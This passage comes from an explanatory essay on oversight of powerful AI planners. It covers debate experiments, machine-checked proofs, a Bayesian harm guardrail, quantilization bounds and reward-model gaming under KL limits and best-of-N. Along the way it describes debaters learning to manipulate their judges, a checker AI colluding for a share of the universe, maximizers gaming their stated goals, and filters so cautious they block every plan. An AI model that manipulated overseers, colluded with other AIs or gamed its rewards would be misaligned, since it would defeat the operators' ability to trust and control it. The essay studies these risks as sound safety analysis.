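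The operators should do better than these volunteers did. The operators' experts could spend months on a plan, whereas the volunteers read a few hundred words, and the researchers had arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic. But checking a plan is also much harder than judging whether a statement about mirror life is true.

Carro and colleagues also had panels of judges discuss their answers. When the judges on a panel were alike, a minority with the right answer gave in to the majority more often than a minority with the wrong one. On diverse panels, minorities with the wrong answer gave in more often. This suggests choosing reviewers with different backgrounds and having them vote before they talk.

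The operators can't read millions of plans, so they would need AIs to do most of the judging. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though that fall may be due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested when debate helps an AI judge. A strong model solved a programming or visual logic problem, a critic said whether the solution was right, and a weaker model gave the verdict. The researchers checked the solutions themselves by testing the programs and comparing the logic answers with a hidden solution. They scored each judge on how well it identified both correct and incorrect answers. Adding the critic raised this score by 14 to 16 points over consultancy, which has no critic, in three of five pairings of models, and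 made no difference in the other two.

Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers, a drop of 7 to 10 percentage points. This is encouraging because accepting a bad plan is the mistake operators most need to avoid. But Elasky and colleagues hypothesize, from just five pairings, that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tests its objections instead of simply accepting them. In the pairings where debate failed, judges did much less checking once a critic had spoken.

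A critic of a computer program can supply an input that makes it fail, and the judge can check whether the program fails on that input. A critic of a plan could say that step 12 cuts the power to a hospital, and the operators could ask an engineer whether that is true. They have no such check for an objection like "the Chinese government will retaliate".

Perhaps the two AIs should cooperate instead of debating. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a procedure in which they settle their disagreement step by step and give the judge a consensus. The paper reports that the weakest judge did 6.3 per cent better on average than with debate, while stronger judges did 2.8 and 3.7 per cent worse.

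Relying on agreement between AIs is risky, however. Yudkowsky imagines one AI that designs nanomachines and another, with different goals, that checks the designs. The checker might let a lethal design through in return for a share of the universe. Two copies of the same oracle might agree because they make the same mistakes.

Training can also teach an AI to exploit its judge. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to manipulate the judge. They also cite a more hopeful finding by Kenton and colleagues that debate training led to less exploitation of flaws in the scoring than a standard method of training with AI feedback. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues of four oversight games, including debate. In all four, oversight succeeded less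 often as the supervised system became stronger.

### Proofs that a machine can check

People can check some outputs without relying on a judge who can be fooled. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows the rules. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how persuasive it sounds. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad with Lean proofs. By 2026 AI systems were also writing research mathematics, some of it with machine-checked proofs.

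People still have to check that the theorem matches what they meant. Experts translated AlphaProof's Olympiad problems into Lean by hand. A careless translation can make a hard problem easy or false because, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers. But reading a theorem's statement is usually far less work than reading its proof, and it doesn't get harder as the AI that writes the proof gets smarter.

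Yudkowsky thinks people can't check any pivotal output, but a pivotal act that needs only a theorem-proving AI, which he had discussed with Ngo, may be an exception. He said such an act would "immediately trump everything else as the obvious line of research to pursue", but that he wouldn't know how to build the AI without killing everyone. AIs now write machine-checked proofs and haven't killed anyone by doing so, although they may be much weaker than the AI he had in mind. Nobody has yet found a theorem whose proof would stop rival AI builders.

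Proofs about software are perhaps the closest thing to a plan that people could check but not write. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification says. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C code, and the project took roughly 20 person-years. An oracle that could write such proofs in hours might help governments build trustworthy devices for monitoring each other's data centres. That would make a treaty easier to sign, though governments would still have to agree to sign it.

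A proof about software also applies only where its assumptions hold. In 2018 researchers revealed Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in common processors that could let one program read another's data. A proof that assumes the hardware works as specified can't rule out such flaws, so someone still has to judge whether the assumptions match the real system.

### A filter that assumes the worst plausible theory

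Scientist AI could also filter the oracle's plans. Some of the researchers behind it had already worked out the mathematics of such a filter, which they call a guardrail, in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024).

They compare it to a committee of wise people who each have a different theory of the world. One of them is right, but nobody knows which. If the members vote on whether an action is dangerous, the one who is right may be outvoted. It would be safer to assume that the most worried member is right, as long as that member's theory is reasonably plausible.

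To decide which theories are plausible enough, the filter ranks them by their probability given the data. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. A smaller α therefore keeps more theories and makes the filter more cautious. Bengio and colleagues prove the following bound:

P(harm | true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | theory) among the theories kept

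With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds at all times, provided that α is less than δ times the filter's prior probability for the true theory. The filter rejects any action for which the bound's right-hand side is above a threshold C.

Here is an invented example with three theories and C set at 5 per cent. The table gives each plan's chance of causing serious harm.

| Plan | Likely theory (90%) | Less likely theory (9%) | Unlikely theory (1%) | Weighted average |
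|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn rivals of a flaw in their method | 0% | 1% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Close large data centres by treaty | 1% | 4% | 30% | 1.6% |
| Attack every data centre's computers | 3% | 40% | 60% | 6.9% |

With α at 0.5, the filter keeps only the likely theory and permits all three plans, including the attack. With α at 0.05, it also keeps the less likely theory and rejects the attack. With α at 0.005, it keeps all three theories and rejects both strong plans, the attack and the treaty, although the treaty's average chance of harm is only 1.6 per cent. It then permits only the warning, which some rivals might ignore. Raising C to 30 per cent would permit the treaty, but it would also permit a plan with a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe under every theory.

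The guarantee can require a much smaller α than this. If the true theory started with a probability of one in 1,000 and the operators want the bound to hold with 95 per cent probability, α must be below 0.00005. A theory with a probability of about one in 20,000 could then block a plan. As with Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, past evidence can't rule out such a theory if its predictions differ from those of the other theories only for what happens when every rival stops.

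Bengio and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. The player had to learn which levers paid well, but the machine exploded if a single payout was too large, so the best levers were also the most dangerous. When α was close to 1, the filter rarely intervened and explosions were common. When α was close to 0, it blocked almost every lever, so there were few explosions and little reward. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a filter that used the weighted average.

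They list overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour. A mentor could show the filter many treaties that did no harm, but could not show it a world in which every rival had already stopped. They also ask how to ensure that the system proposing actions has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate. They leave the task of supplying the filter with data about harm to future work.

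Rejecting every plan is also dangerous for the operators. In the earlier model with six rivals, doing nothing for two years carries a 76 per cent chance of disaster. If the filter counts disasters that the rivals cause, it will reject doing nothing as well, leaving the operators with no permitted option. If it counts only the harm that the plan causes, it will reject the treaty and allow the operators to do nothing.

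## Quantilization and the arithmetic of a middle ground

Quantilization changes how the oracle chooses a plan, whereas a filter judges the plan after the oracle has chosen it. The oracle picks at random from the better plans that people would write anyway, instead of searching for the best plan that anyone could write. Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at MIRI, proposed the method in 2015. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), describes a quantilizer as a compromise between a human and an expected utility maximizer, which always takes the option with the highest average score.

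### How a quantilizer chooses

The operators need a reference distribution D, which gives the probability that a person would write each plan, and a score U, which estimates how well each plan would work. They also choose a number q between 0 and 1. The quantilizer ranks the plans by score and keeps the best ones until their combined reference probability reaches q. It then picks one of them at random, in proportion to their reference probabilities. In the notation of Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, the probability of picking plan a is:

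Q(a) = D(a) / q if a is above the cutoff, and 0 if it is below

A plan that straddles the cutoff gets whatever probability is left over. In this invented example with four plans, the last three columns give the chance that the quantilizer picks each plan.

| Plan | Reference probability | Score | q = 0.1 | q = 0.05 | q = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a warning | 60% | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
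| Lobby one government | 30% | 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Negotiate a treaty | 8% | 20 | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| Sabotage data centres | 2% | 40 | 20% | 40% | 100% |

When q is 1, the quantilizer imitates people. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer that considers only plans people might write. In between, it favors plans that score well but can't give all its probability to a rare one. That makes it stricter than a rule such as "accept any plan that scores at least 15", which would let the oracle choose sabotage every time.

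### The bound and its proof

Let h(a) be the harm that plan a would do. The function h can be unknown, but it must never be negative. Let c be the average harm of plans drawn from the reference distribution. Taylor's bound caps a quantilizer's expected harm at c/q.

The proof takes two steps. By construction, the quantilizer never picks a plan more than 1/q times as often as people would, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every plan. Multiplying both sides by h(a) preserves the inequality because h(a) is not negative. Adding up over all plans gives:

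Σ Q(a) × h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × h(a) = c/q

So a quantilizer that picks from the top 10 per cent does at most ten times as much harm on average as people's own plans would, and one that picks from the top 1 per cent does at most 100 times as much. Suppose sabotage in the table does 50 units of harm and the other plans do none. The reference average is then 1 unit. With q at 0.1, the quantilizer's expected harm is 20 per cent of 50, or 10 units, which is exactly the limit of ten times the reference average.

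The proof doesn't use the score U, so the bound holds even if U is badly wrong or its designer wanted to do harm, provided the oracle really samples this way.

### Why no planner can promise more

Any other way of choosing plans raises the probability of some plan b the most, making it t times as likely as under the reference distribution D. If b is the only harmful plan and the average harm under D is c, then b must do c/D(b) units of harm. The planner picks b with probability t × D(b), so its expected harm is t × c.

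Any planner that guarantees harm below c/q, whatever the harm function is, therefore can't make any plan more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. A quantilizer gives the highest-scoring plans as much probability as that limit allows, so no planner with the same guarantee can get a higher average score.

Carey points out that many methods fail this test because they add a bonus for resembling human behaviour to each option's score, then choose the option with the highest total. If people would write the chosen plan once in a billion tries, a planner that always chooses it may do a billion times as much harm as they do on average.

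Operators who knew something about the harm could do better. If they knew that only sabotage was dangerous, they would rule it out and choose the treaty. The bound is for operators who don't know which plan to rule out. *Mild optimization*, a page on an alignment wiki, explains that a quantilizer behaves as if an adversary could make unusual outcomes extremely bad. The page also notes that if good long-run outcomes are very improbable on the present course, a quantilizer would tend to fall short of them. A world in which every rival has stopped is probably such an outcome.

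### When there is room for a plan that works

Three quantities determine how much a quantilizer can do about rival builders. Let p be the share of reference plans that would stop every rival, let c be the average harm of reference plans, as before, and let C be the most expected harm that the operators will accept. Assume for now that the oracle's score ranks every successful plan above every failure. The condition below is derived from Taylor's bound.

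To guarantee that harm stays within C, the operators need c/q ≤ C, which means q ≥ c/C. To be nearly certain of success, they need the top fraction q to contain only successful plans, which means q ≤ p. They can have both only if:

p ≥ c/C

If that condition fails, the smallest safe q is c/C, and the top fraction then includes plans that fail as well as all those that succeed. The chance of picking a successful one is p/q, so the best chance of success with guaranteed safety is:

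pC/c

Suppose one reference plan in a million would stop every rival, so p = 10⁻⁶. A catastrophe scores 1 and every other outcome scores 0. The operators accept a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, so C = 0.01. The result then depends on c.

| Average harm of reference plans (c) | Smallest safe q | Chance of success at that q | Limit on catastrophe if q = p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁷ | nearly 100% | 0.1% |
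| 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ | nearly 100% | 1% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ | 10% | 10% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 0.1% | none |

If c is 10⁻⁹, any q between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ makes the plan both safe enough and nearly certain to work. If c is 10⁻⁵, the operators can guarantee safety only by accepting a 0.1 per cent chance of success. Setting q at 10⁻⁶ would make success nearly certain, but the bound on expected harm would then be 10, which is no limit because harm can't exceed 1.

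The condition is easier to interpret as c/p ≤ C. If C is 1 per cent, people's plans may cause at most one catastrophe for every 100 that succeed, counting the catastrophes from plans that fail as well. The rarity of success doesn't matter by itself, because the ratio stays the same if p falls from one in a million to one in a billion and the average harm also falls a thousandfold. The weakness claim, even in the mild form that hardly any human plan would work, is therefore not enough to rule out a middle ground without an estimate of how often human plans go catastrophically wrong.

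That frequency is very hard to measure. If the operators could watch n randomly chosen plans play out and saw no catastrophe, they could be 95 per cent confident that c was below about 3/n. Showing that c is below 10⁻⁹ would mean watching about three billion plans. People have carried out many billions of ordinary plans without ending the world, but very few of those were attempts to stop every company and government from doing something valuable. The operators would therefore have to guess c, and an error of a factor of 10,000 would move them from the top row of the table to the bottom.

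An imperfect score does less damage. If the oracle ranks ten failures as highly as each real success, the operators' chance of success at q = p falls to about one in eleven and the mix of plans that gets through changes slightly, but the limit on harm stays the same.

The bound is useful only if h is the chance that the plan itself causes a catastrophe. If h also includes disasters the rivals would have caused anyway, no value of q is safe.

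### What the bound leaves open

The true risk can be far below the limit. At q = p, the quantilizer picks only from the successful plans, so the risk is r, the share of successful plans that are catastrophic. Successful plans contribute p × r to the average harm c, so r can't be more than c/p.

With c at 10⁻⁹, r is at most 0.1 per cent whatever the plans are like. With c at 10⁻⁵, r could be anything from 0 to 1. The catastrophes might come almost entirely from plans that fail, such as a bungled cyberattack that starts a nuclear war but leaves some rivals at work. Then r might be one in 10,000, and operators could use a q of one in a million quite safely. Or most of the plans that succeed might be catastrophic, because wrecking the world economy is one of the surest ways to stop people from building AI. The bound is the same in both cases, and the operators don't know which they are in.

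If more than half of all successful plans are catastrophic, c is more than p/2, and the condition fails for every C below one half. Bensinger argues that successful plans are mostly lethal among all plans that could be written. If the same were true of plans that people write, it would rule out a guaranteed middle ground, but those plans have a different distribution with a different r.

Since the bound holds for any score, operators can try to lower r by changing the score, for example by subtracting a penalty for impact. A maximizer searches out any flaw in such a penalty, such as a low impact score for secretly killing engineers. *Mild optimization* argues that a planner that optimizes less hard is less likely to exploit flaws in an impact measure, so the two methods complement each other. At q = 10⁻⁶, a quantilizer has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of picking a murderous plan that people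 would write once in a billion times, however well the plan scores.

### Harm that benefits can cancel

The proof fails if h can be negative, that is, if some plans do hidden good that offsets the hidden harm of others. Suppose 99 plans in 100 each do one unit of good that the score doesn't include, and the other plan, which has the highest score, does 99 units of harm. The average harm is zero, so the reference distribution looks harmless, but a quantilizer with q at 0.01 picks the harmful plan every time.

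Carey works out what can still be guaranteed. He splits the true value of an action into an explicit reward, which the designer wrote down, and an implicit reward, which the designer left out. He then assumes that human demonstrations lose no more than k of implicit reward on average. If the implicit reward can never be above zero, this is Taylor's case, and quantilization gives the best guarantee. If it can be positive but has an upper limit B, the guarantee gets weaker:

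expected implicit reward ≥ −k/q − B × (1 − q)/q

With q at 10⁻⁶, each unit of possible hidden benefit allows almost a million units of hidden loss. If the implicit reward has no limit in either direction, Carey proves that every planner except one that exactly imitates people can do arbitrarily badly. If hidden losses are limited but hidden benefits aren't, the best guarantee comes from either pure imitation or pure maximization, though this helps little when the limit on losses is human extinction.

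The operators can restore the bound by counting harms without subtracting benefits, but this makes c larger, perhaps much larger. Any serious attempt to change what powerful governments do could cause a war or prevent one. Suppose a typical reference plan has a one in 1,000 chance of each, and that the war would be catastrophic. The two effects cancel on average, but only the harm counts, so c is now 0.001. With C at 0.01, q can't be below 0.1, and the chance of success is at most ten times p, or one in 100,000 if p is one in a million.

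The wars that some plans cause and the wars that others prevent don't cancel out. A war between the countries that make chips and the countries that buy them would stop much AI development, so plans that lead to war may score higher than plans that prevent it. A quantilizer would then keep the plans that lead to war and discard the ones that prevent it. MIRI lists this among the method's weaknesses and reports that Taylor found quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have either very good or very bad consequences.

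### Who writes the reference plans

Everything so far depends on the reference distribution, which the operators have to choose. Random movements would be useless, because a robot making them will almost never produce a cup of coffee, and a quantilizer would need an extremely small q to get one. If people steering the robot by joystick make coffee half the time, a quantilizer that picks from the top quarter of their attempts will do better than they do.

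Changing the writers changes both p and c, and the ratio c/p determines whether there is room for a middle ground. Suppose that p is 10⁻⁹ and c is 10⁻⁷ among plans by the general public, while p is 10⁻⁵ and c is 10⁻⁸ among plans by experienced arms-control negotiators. The public's plans would cause 100 catastrophes for each success, and the negotiators' plans would cause one for every 1,000 successes. These figures are guesses, but they suggest that choosing the writers carefully might achieve more than choosing q carefully. The writers' rare ideas also have to be safe, because at q = 10⁻⁶ a plan that one writer in a million would propose can dominate the plans the oracle chooses from, and a million people include some who want everyone dead.

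It is unclear what "the probability that a person would write this plan" means. A perfect predictor of one negotiator might assign nearly all the probability to a single plan. The best 1 per cent of that distribution is just the same plan, so the quantilizer adds nothing. To get a useful spread, the operators need many writers, or one writer in many circumstances that differ in details such as what she read that morning.

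In practice the operators would use a language model trained on human text, which adds a second factor. In *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021), Carey notes that such models can be treated as quantilizers, but that their guarantees are very weak because q equals the probability that a person would have written the prompt. The reasoning resembles the proof of the bound. The probability of a text given a prompt is at most the probability of the text divided by the probability of the prompt. If the operators begin with "This plan stopped every rival AI builder without harming anyone", and one document in a billion would contain anything like that sentence, the model's continuation could be a billion times as harmful as typical human writing, even before the oracle ranks any plans.

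A person might also write "build a superintelligent AI and tell it to stop them". MIRI presents quantilization as an answer to the worry that an AI aiming only for good-enough results might build a maximizer, since that is a good-enough way to get almost anything done. A quantilizer will avoid this if it would be a bizarre plan for a person to write. But some of the people asked to write these plans wouldn't find it bizarre, since several companies are already trying to build AIs that do AI research. The operators would have to exclude such plans, or count every plan that creates an uncontrolled AI as a catastrophe and accept a higher c.

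### Whether any reference plan works

If p is zero, no choice of q will help, and for some of the plans in this debate p is effectively zero. One such plan uses Yudkowsky's laboratory that makes proteins from an emailed DNA sequence. If the design needs 1,000 particular letters, someone who guessed each of the four possible letters at random would write the right sequence with probability 4⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁶⁰². A quantilizer with any reasonable q would almost never propose it. This makes quantilization safe against lethal nanotechnology, but it also means quantilization can't be used to get helpful nanotechnology.

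A quantilizer can be good at picking out a plan that people already have but don't believe in. In early 1917 a fair number of naval officers, asked how to protect merchant ships, would have written "sail them in convoys". If one in ten had, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 and an accurate score would have picked convoys every time, while multiplying the risk of trusting a random officer by at most ten. Much therefore depends on why nobody has stopped the rival builders. If someone has already written a good plan that has been ignored, p may be well above one in a million. But if stopping the rivals takes an idea that no human would have, p is tiny and c would have to be even smaller.

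### Using a quantilizer more than once

The bound applies to a single choice from one distribution. Suppose a plan has ten steps and the operators quantilize each step separately at q = 0.1. Each step can be up to ten times as likely as it would be if people chose it, so a particular sequence of ten steps can be up to 10¹⁰ times as likely. If the operators instead quantilize the whole plan at once with the same q, any sequence can be at most ten times as likely.

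This matters only for harm that comes from the combination of steps. If the damage from each step simply adds up, quantilizing each step separately still multiplies the total by at most ten. Taylor illustrates the dangerous case with a program that buys or sells one share every minute. People would do either with equal probability, so no single trade can be more than twice as likely as normal. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million trades it runs the record as a program, so the right sequence of ordinary trades could launch a hostile AI.

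Nobody expects that particular accident, but a plan to stop rival builders is a long series of interdependent steps, and the rivals will respond to it, so the operators will want to consult the oracle repeatedly. With c at 10⁻⁹ and C at 0.01, the factors from all the consultations can multiply to at most 10⁷. That allows seven consultations with q at 0.1, or 23 with q at 0.5, a mild setting that only rules out the worse half of what people would do. Even at the mild setting, weekly consultations would reach the limit in less than six months.

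They could quantilize once over complete policies, each of which says what to do in every situation, but Soares's argument about branching plans suggests that no such policy could be written out in full. It would be better to quantilize only the opening decision, such as which inspectors to appoint and what powers to give them, and let those people decide the rest unaided. Decisions people make unaided are already in the reference distribution, so they don't add to the factor. The drawback is that the oracle's intelligence stops helping after the opening decision.

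### Is a quantilizer just an oracle with a short answer?

One critic dismissed quantilizers on information-theoretic grounds, arguing that a q-quantilizer is, for practical purposes, an ordinary optimizer whose answer may contain at most log₂(1/q) bits. If q is one in a million, that is about 20 bits, less than three typed characters. MIRI had already considered making AIs safe by restricting their output and had not been satisfied, so the critic judged quantilizers a failure too.

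Let q = 2⁻ⁿ, and suppose the reference distribution favours short plans, so that a plan of n bits has a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ.

- *A quantilizer does at least as well as the short-answer optimizer.* The best plan of n bits takes up about a 2⁻ⁿ share of the distribution by itself. Everything in the top 2⁻ⁿ must therefore be at least as good.
- *The short-answer optimizer does at least as well as a quantilizer.* Imagine a numbered list of plans that a computer draws at random from the distribution by a fixed procedure. About one plan in 2ⁿ belongs to the top 2⁻ⁿ, so the list probably contains one within its first few multiples of 2ⁿ entries. The optimizer can give that plan's number in slightly more than n bits.

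Both halves hold only up to a constant number of extra bits, which covers things like describing the procedure that generates the list.

The first half fails when the reference distribution is human plans. The best 20-bit computer program might be something no person would ever write, so its share of the human distribution could be far below one in a million, and a quantilizer would not necessarily match it. The second half still holds in a changed form. A quantilizer over human plans has about as much power as an oracle that reads a list of about a million plans drawn from a model of human writers and replies with the number of one of them. That setup combines an imitation of people with a very intelligent 20-bit choice.

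So the critic was right about how much selection a quantilizer can do, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because twenty bits of selection can be dangerous or harmless depending on the options. An oracle that replies with the number of a plan on a list of human plans can't write a DNA sequence or a manipulative speech unless a person would have written it.

The list version also requires less trust in the oracle. A plan can be chosen only if it is on the list, and the chance that it appears among N random draws is at most N times its reference probability. As in Taylor's proof, it follows that expected harm is at most N × c, even if the oracle deliberately chooses the worst plan on the list. The operators would need a separate, trusted system to write the list, and the oracle must have no influence on the list and no other way to send messages. The list must also be long enough to be likely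 to include a successful plan. If p is one in a million, a million draws have a 63 per cent chance of including one, and three million have a 95 per cent chance.

The operators can then add human reviewers. Suppose the reviewers catch all but a share f of the catastrophic plans in the reference distribution, weighted by how often people would write them. If the oracle gets only one submission, the limit falls to N × c × f, because a catastrophic plan must both appear on the list and fool the reviewers to get through. In the earlier bad case, where c is 10⁻⁵ and N is a million, an f of one in 1,000 gives a limit of 1 per cent, which is the level the operators said they would accept.

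This is better than having the oracle search 100 million plans of its own for one the reviewers will approve. Most of the people who wrote the plans on the list weren't trying to fool anyone, and other people can usually follow what they meant. Still, an f of one in 1,000 would be hard to achieve. The volunteers in Carro and colleagues' debate experiment were wrong 42 per cent of the time, and reviewers who missed that share of catastrophic plans would lower the limit by only a little more than half.

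### Setting q by calculation

So far the operators have picked C, the harm they will accept, by hand. They could calculate it from what they expect to gain. In the earlier model with six rivals, stopping all of them removes a 76 per cent chance of disaster within two years. For any q from p upwards, the quantilizer succeeds with probability p/q and does at most c/q of harm, so its net benefit is at least:

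(0.76 × p − c) / q

If c is less than 0.76 × p, the guaranteed result is better than doing nothing and improves as q falls towards p, so the operators should set q at p. If c is more than that, the guaranteed result is worse than doing nothing at every q, and they shouldn't use the quantilizer unless they know more about the harm. With p at one in a million and c at 10⁻⁷, under this rule they would accept a catastrophe risk of up to 10 per cent. Whether they should depends entirely on the 76 per cent, which is invented here and would be disputed in reality. Operators who overestimate the danger from their rivals will calculate that they may take terrible risks.

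Jeremy Gillen calls his more general method soft optimization. It assumes that the planner has learned what people value from examples, and that it has a generalization bound, a limit on how wrong the learned model is on average for ordinary plans. Researchers can often estimate this limit by testing the model on examples kept out of training. Gillen then looks for the way of choosing plans that does best in the worst case, over all the possible true values consistent with the limit. The answer is often a quantilizer, with q set by the quality of the learned values instead of by the designer. As the planner learns more about what people want, q falls and the planner optimizes harder. In some of his examples with 40 possible policies, the method also drops the policies with the highest scores, because those scores are too uncertain.

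The operators would learn little from this about a plan to stop every rival. People set a limit on the average error for ordinary plans using plans whose results they can evaluate, and that limit must be extremely tight to justify a q of one in a million. Gillen wants such a planner for bounded jobs in alignment research, like running an experiment or solving a mathematical problem.

A calculated q may also be hard to stick to. As long as q is above p, halving it doubles both the chance of success and the limit on harm. No halving looks worse than the one before, so operators who hear that a rival is a month ahead will be tempted to halve q again.

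## What happens when trained models are held close to human behaviour

Taylor's proof assumes that the quantilizer samples exactly from the best fraction of a known distribution, but a trained system has to learn that distribution from examples. In 2019 Carey built quantilizers that learn from examples to see how well they prevent specification gaming, in which a system scores well on its stated goal without doing what its designer wanted. He used three simulated tasks, each with a stated goal that differs from the true one.

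| Task | Stated goal | What a maximizer did | Human games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a car out of a valley to a finish line | Be as far right as possible | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing | 901 |
| Make a one-legged robot hop forward | Lean forward | Leaned forward and fell over | 3,835 |
| Play pinball without trapping the ball | Score points | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it scored indefinitely | 380 |

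Carey ranked the human games by their score on the stated goal and trained a neural network to imitate only the best fraction q. In all three tasks, these quantilizers did better on the true goal than the maximizers, which scored high on the stated goal by gaming it.

The results are less encouraging when the quantilizers are compared with a network that imitated all the human games. With q at 0.01, the quantilizer was substantially better than the imitator at hopping. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator in the other two tasks, even in pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. A shortage of examples may be part of the reason, since the best 1 per cent of 380 pinball games is about four games.

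### Two restrictions in common use

Developers of language models often use a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. They train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. To keep it from drifting too far, they penalise its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model they started with. If P(x) is the probability that the new model gives answer x, and B(x) is the probability that the base model does, then:

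KL(P‖B) = Σ P(x) × log( P(x) / B(x) )

The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Training then maximises:

average reward − β × KL(P‖B)

A larger β keeps the new model closer to the base. Developers can also limit its divergence from the base to a fixed number of nats.

The other method, best-of-N, needs no further training of the language model. The developer draws N answers from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. This approximates a quantilizer with q near 1/N, because no answer can become more than N times as likely as it was under the base model. The cutoff is less sharp, because there is about a 37 per cent chance that none of the N answers is in the top 1/N, in which case best-of-N returns an answer below the quantilizer's cutoff.

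A KL limit restricts rare answers much less than a quantilizer does, because it limits only an average. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 has a divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats, from its reference distribution. It can raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion plan to at most one in ten million. Another planner with the same divergence could choose that plan about a quarter of the time and write ordinary plans otherwise. Operators who replaced the quantilizer with a KL limit of 4.6 nats would therefore lose most of their protection against a rare, catastrophic plan.

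### When the score is wrong

Whether a planner uses this freedom depends on what it gains by doing so. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) divides the reward into the true value of an answer and an error, and shows that the result depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. An error is heavy-tailed if its extreme values are more common than any exponential decline would allow.

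Suppose the chance that a base model's answer has a reward error above t is t⁻³, which is heavy-tailed. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. A trained model that gives such answers 1 per cent of the time gains at least 10 points of average reward and diverges from the base model by about 0.15 nats. If it instead gives answers with errors above a million once in 100,000 times, it still gains at least 10 points but diverges by only about 0.0003 nats. With even larger and rarer errors, average reward can rise without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero. Nearly all the trained model's answers stay the same as the base model's, so they are no more useful, and the rare remaining answers could be very harmful.

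If the chance of an error above t is e⁻ᵗ instead, the same two strategies each require about 10 nats of KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, relaxing the KL penalty keeps improving the answers, without limit if true value is unbounded.

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 texts written by a language model followed roughly a bell curve, which is light-tailed. A search for texts with extreme scores also found nothing worth exploiting. Using the best one 1 per cent of the time would have raised the divergence from the original model by 13.35 nats and the average reward by only 0.026. But the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and Kwa and colleagues think the errors in real reward models probably aren't independent of true value. They point to experiments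 by Gao and colleagues (2023) in which training harder on small reward models eventually made answers worse.

Operators can avoid heavy tails by scoring each plan only on its probability of stopping the rivals, which can't exceed 1. But even with a bounded score, a planner that searches hard enough can find bad plans that score well.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how much this matters for best-of-N. Let ε be the typical size of the score's error on the base model's answers (the root mean square), with true value between 0 and 1. Let C be the coverage coefficient, which is large if the base model rarely gives the answers that an ideal planner would choose. Leaving out constant factors, best-of-N falls short of the ideal planner by at most:

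C × log(1/ε) / N + √(N × ε²)

Drawing more answers shrinks the first term because the sample is more likely to include a good one. But it also increases the second term, because the sample is more likely to include a bad answer with a high score. If ε is 0.01, the second term is 0.1 when N is 100 and 1 when N is 10,000, where the formula no longer guarantees anything. Huang and colleagues also prove that the loss does grow this way on some problems.

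In tests on school mathematics, they drew 8,192 answers to each question from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, and used each of four reward models to pick the best. Compared with taking a single answer, picking with the largest reward model raised accuracy by 13.1 per cent, while picking with the smallest lowered it by 5.6 per cent.

### Picking less greedily

Huang and colleagues propose a repair called inference-time pessimism. It multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by a weight:

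weight = max( (score − λ) / β, 0 )

A larger β makes the method more cautious. The cutoff λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To apply the method, the developer draws a batch of answers, estimates λ from their scores, and then considers each answer in turn, accepting it with a probability proportional to its weight.

A quantilizer raises the probability of every answer above its cutoff by the same factor. Here, higher-scoring answers get a larger boost, but when β is small no answer becomes more than about 1/β times as likely (again with scores between 0 and 1). The proof of Taylor's bound requires only a cap on how much more likely any answer can become, so the bound also holds here, with β roughly in place of q.

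Drawing more answers no longer pushes the result below its guaranteed level, because β now sets the caution and N sets only the amount of computation. The guarantee is also within a constant factor of the best possible for any method with a given score error. Huang and colleagues note that the distribution produced by a KL penalty can fall short of this standard no matter how its β is set. This is another reason to prefer a cap on each answer to a limit on the average.

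In the school mathematics test where best-of-N lost 5.6 per cent, pessimism gained 0.9 per cent. With the largest reward model, it gained 12.4 per cent, slightly less than best-of-N. Many of the differences across the tests were too small to be statistically significant, and the researchers reported pessimism's results at its best β. The method is most useful when the score is poor, but to choose β well, the operators would need some idea of how poor the score is.

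### When the model of people is wrong

Even a perfect cap only limits how far a planner diverges from the base model, which is itself only a prediction of what people would do. Suppose a person would never press a certain button, but the base model is uncertain and assigns pressing it a probability of 1 in 1,000. A planner that copies the base model exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes does something the person never would.

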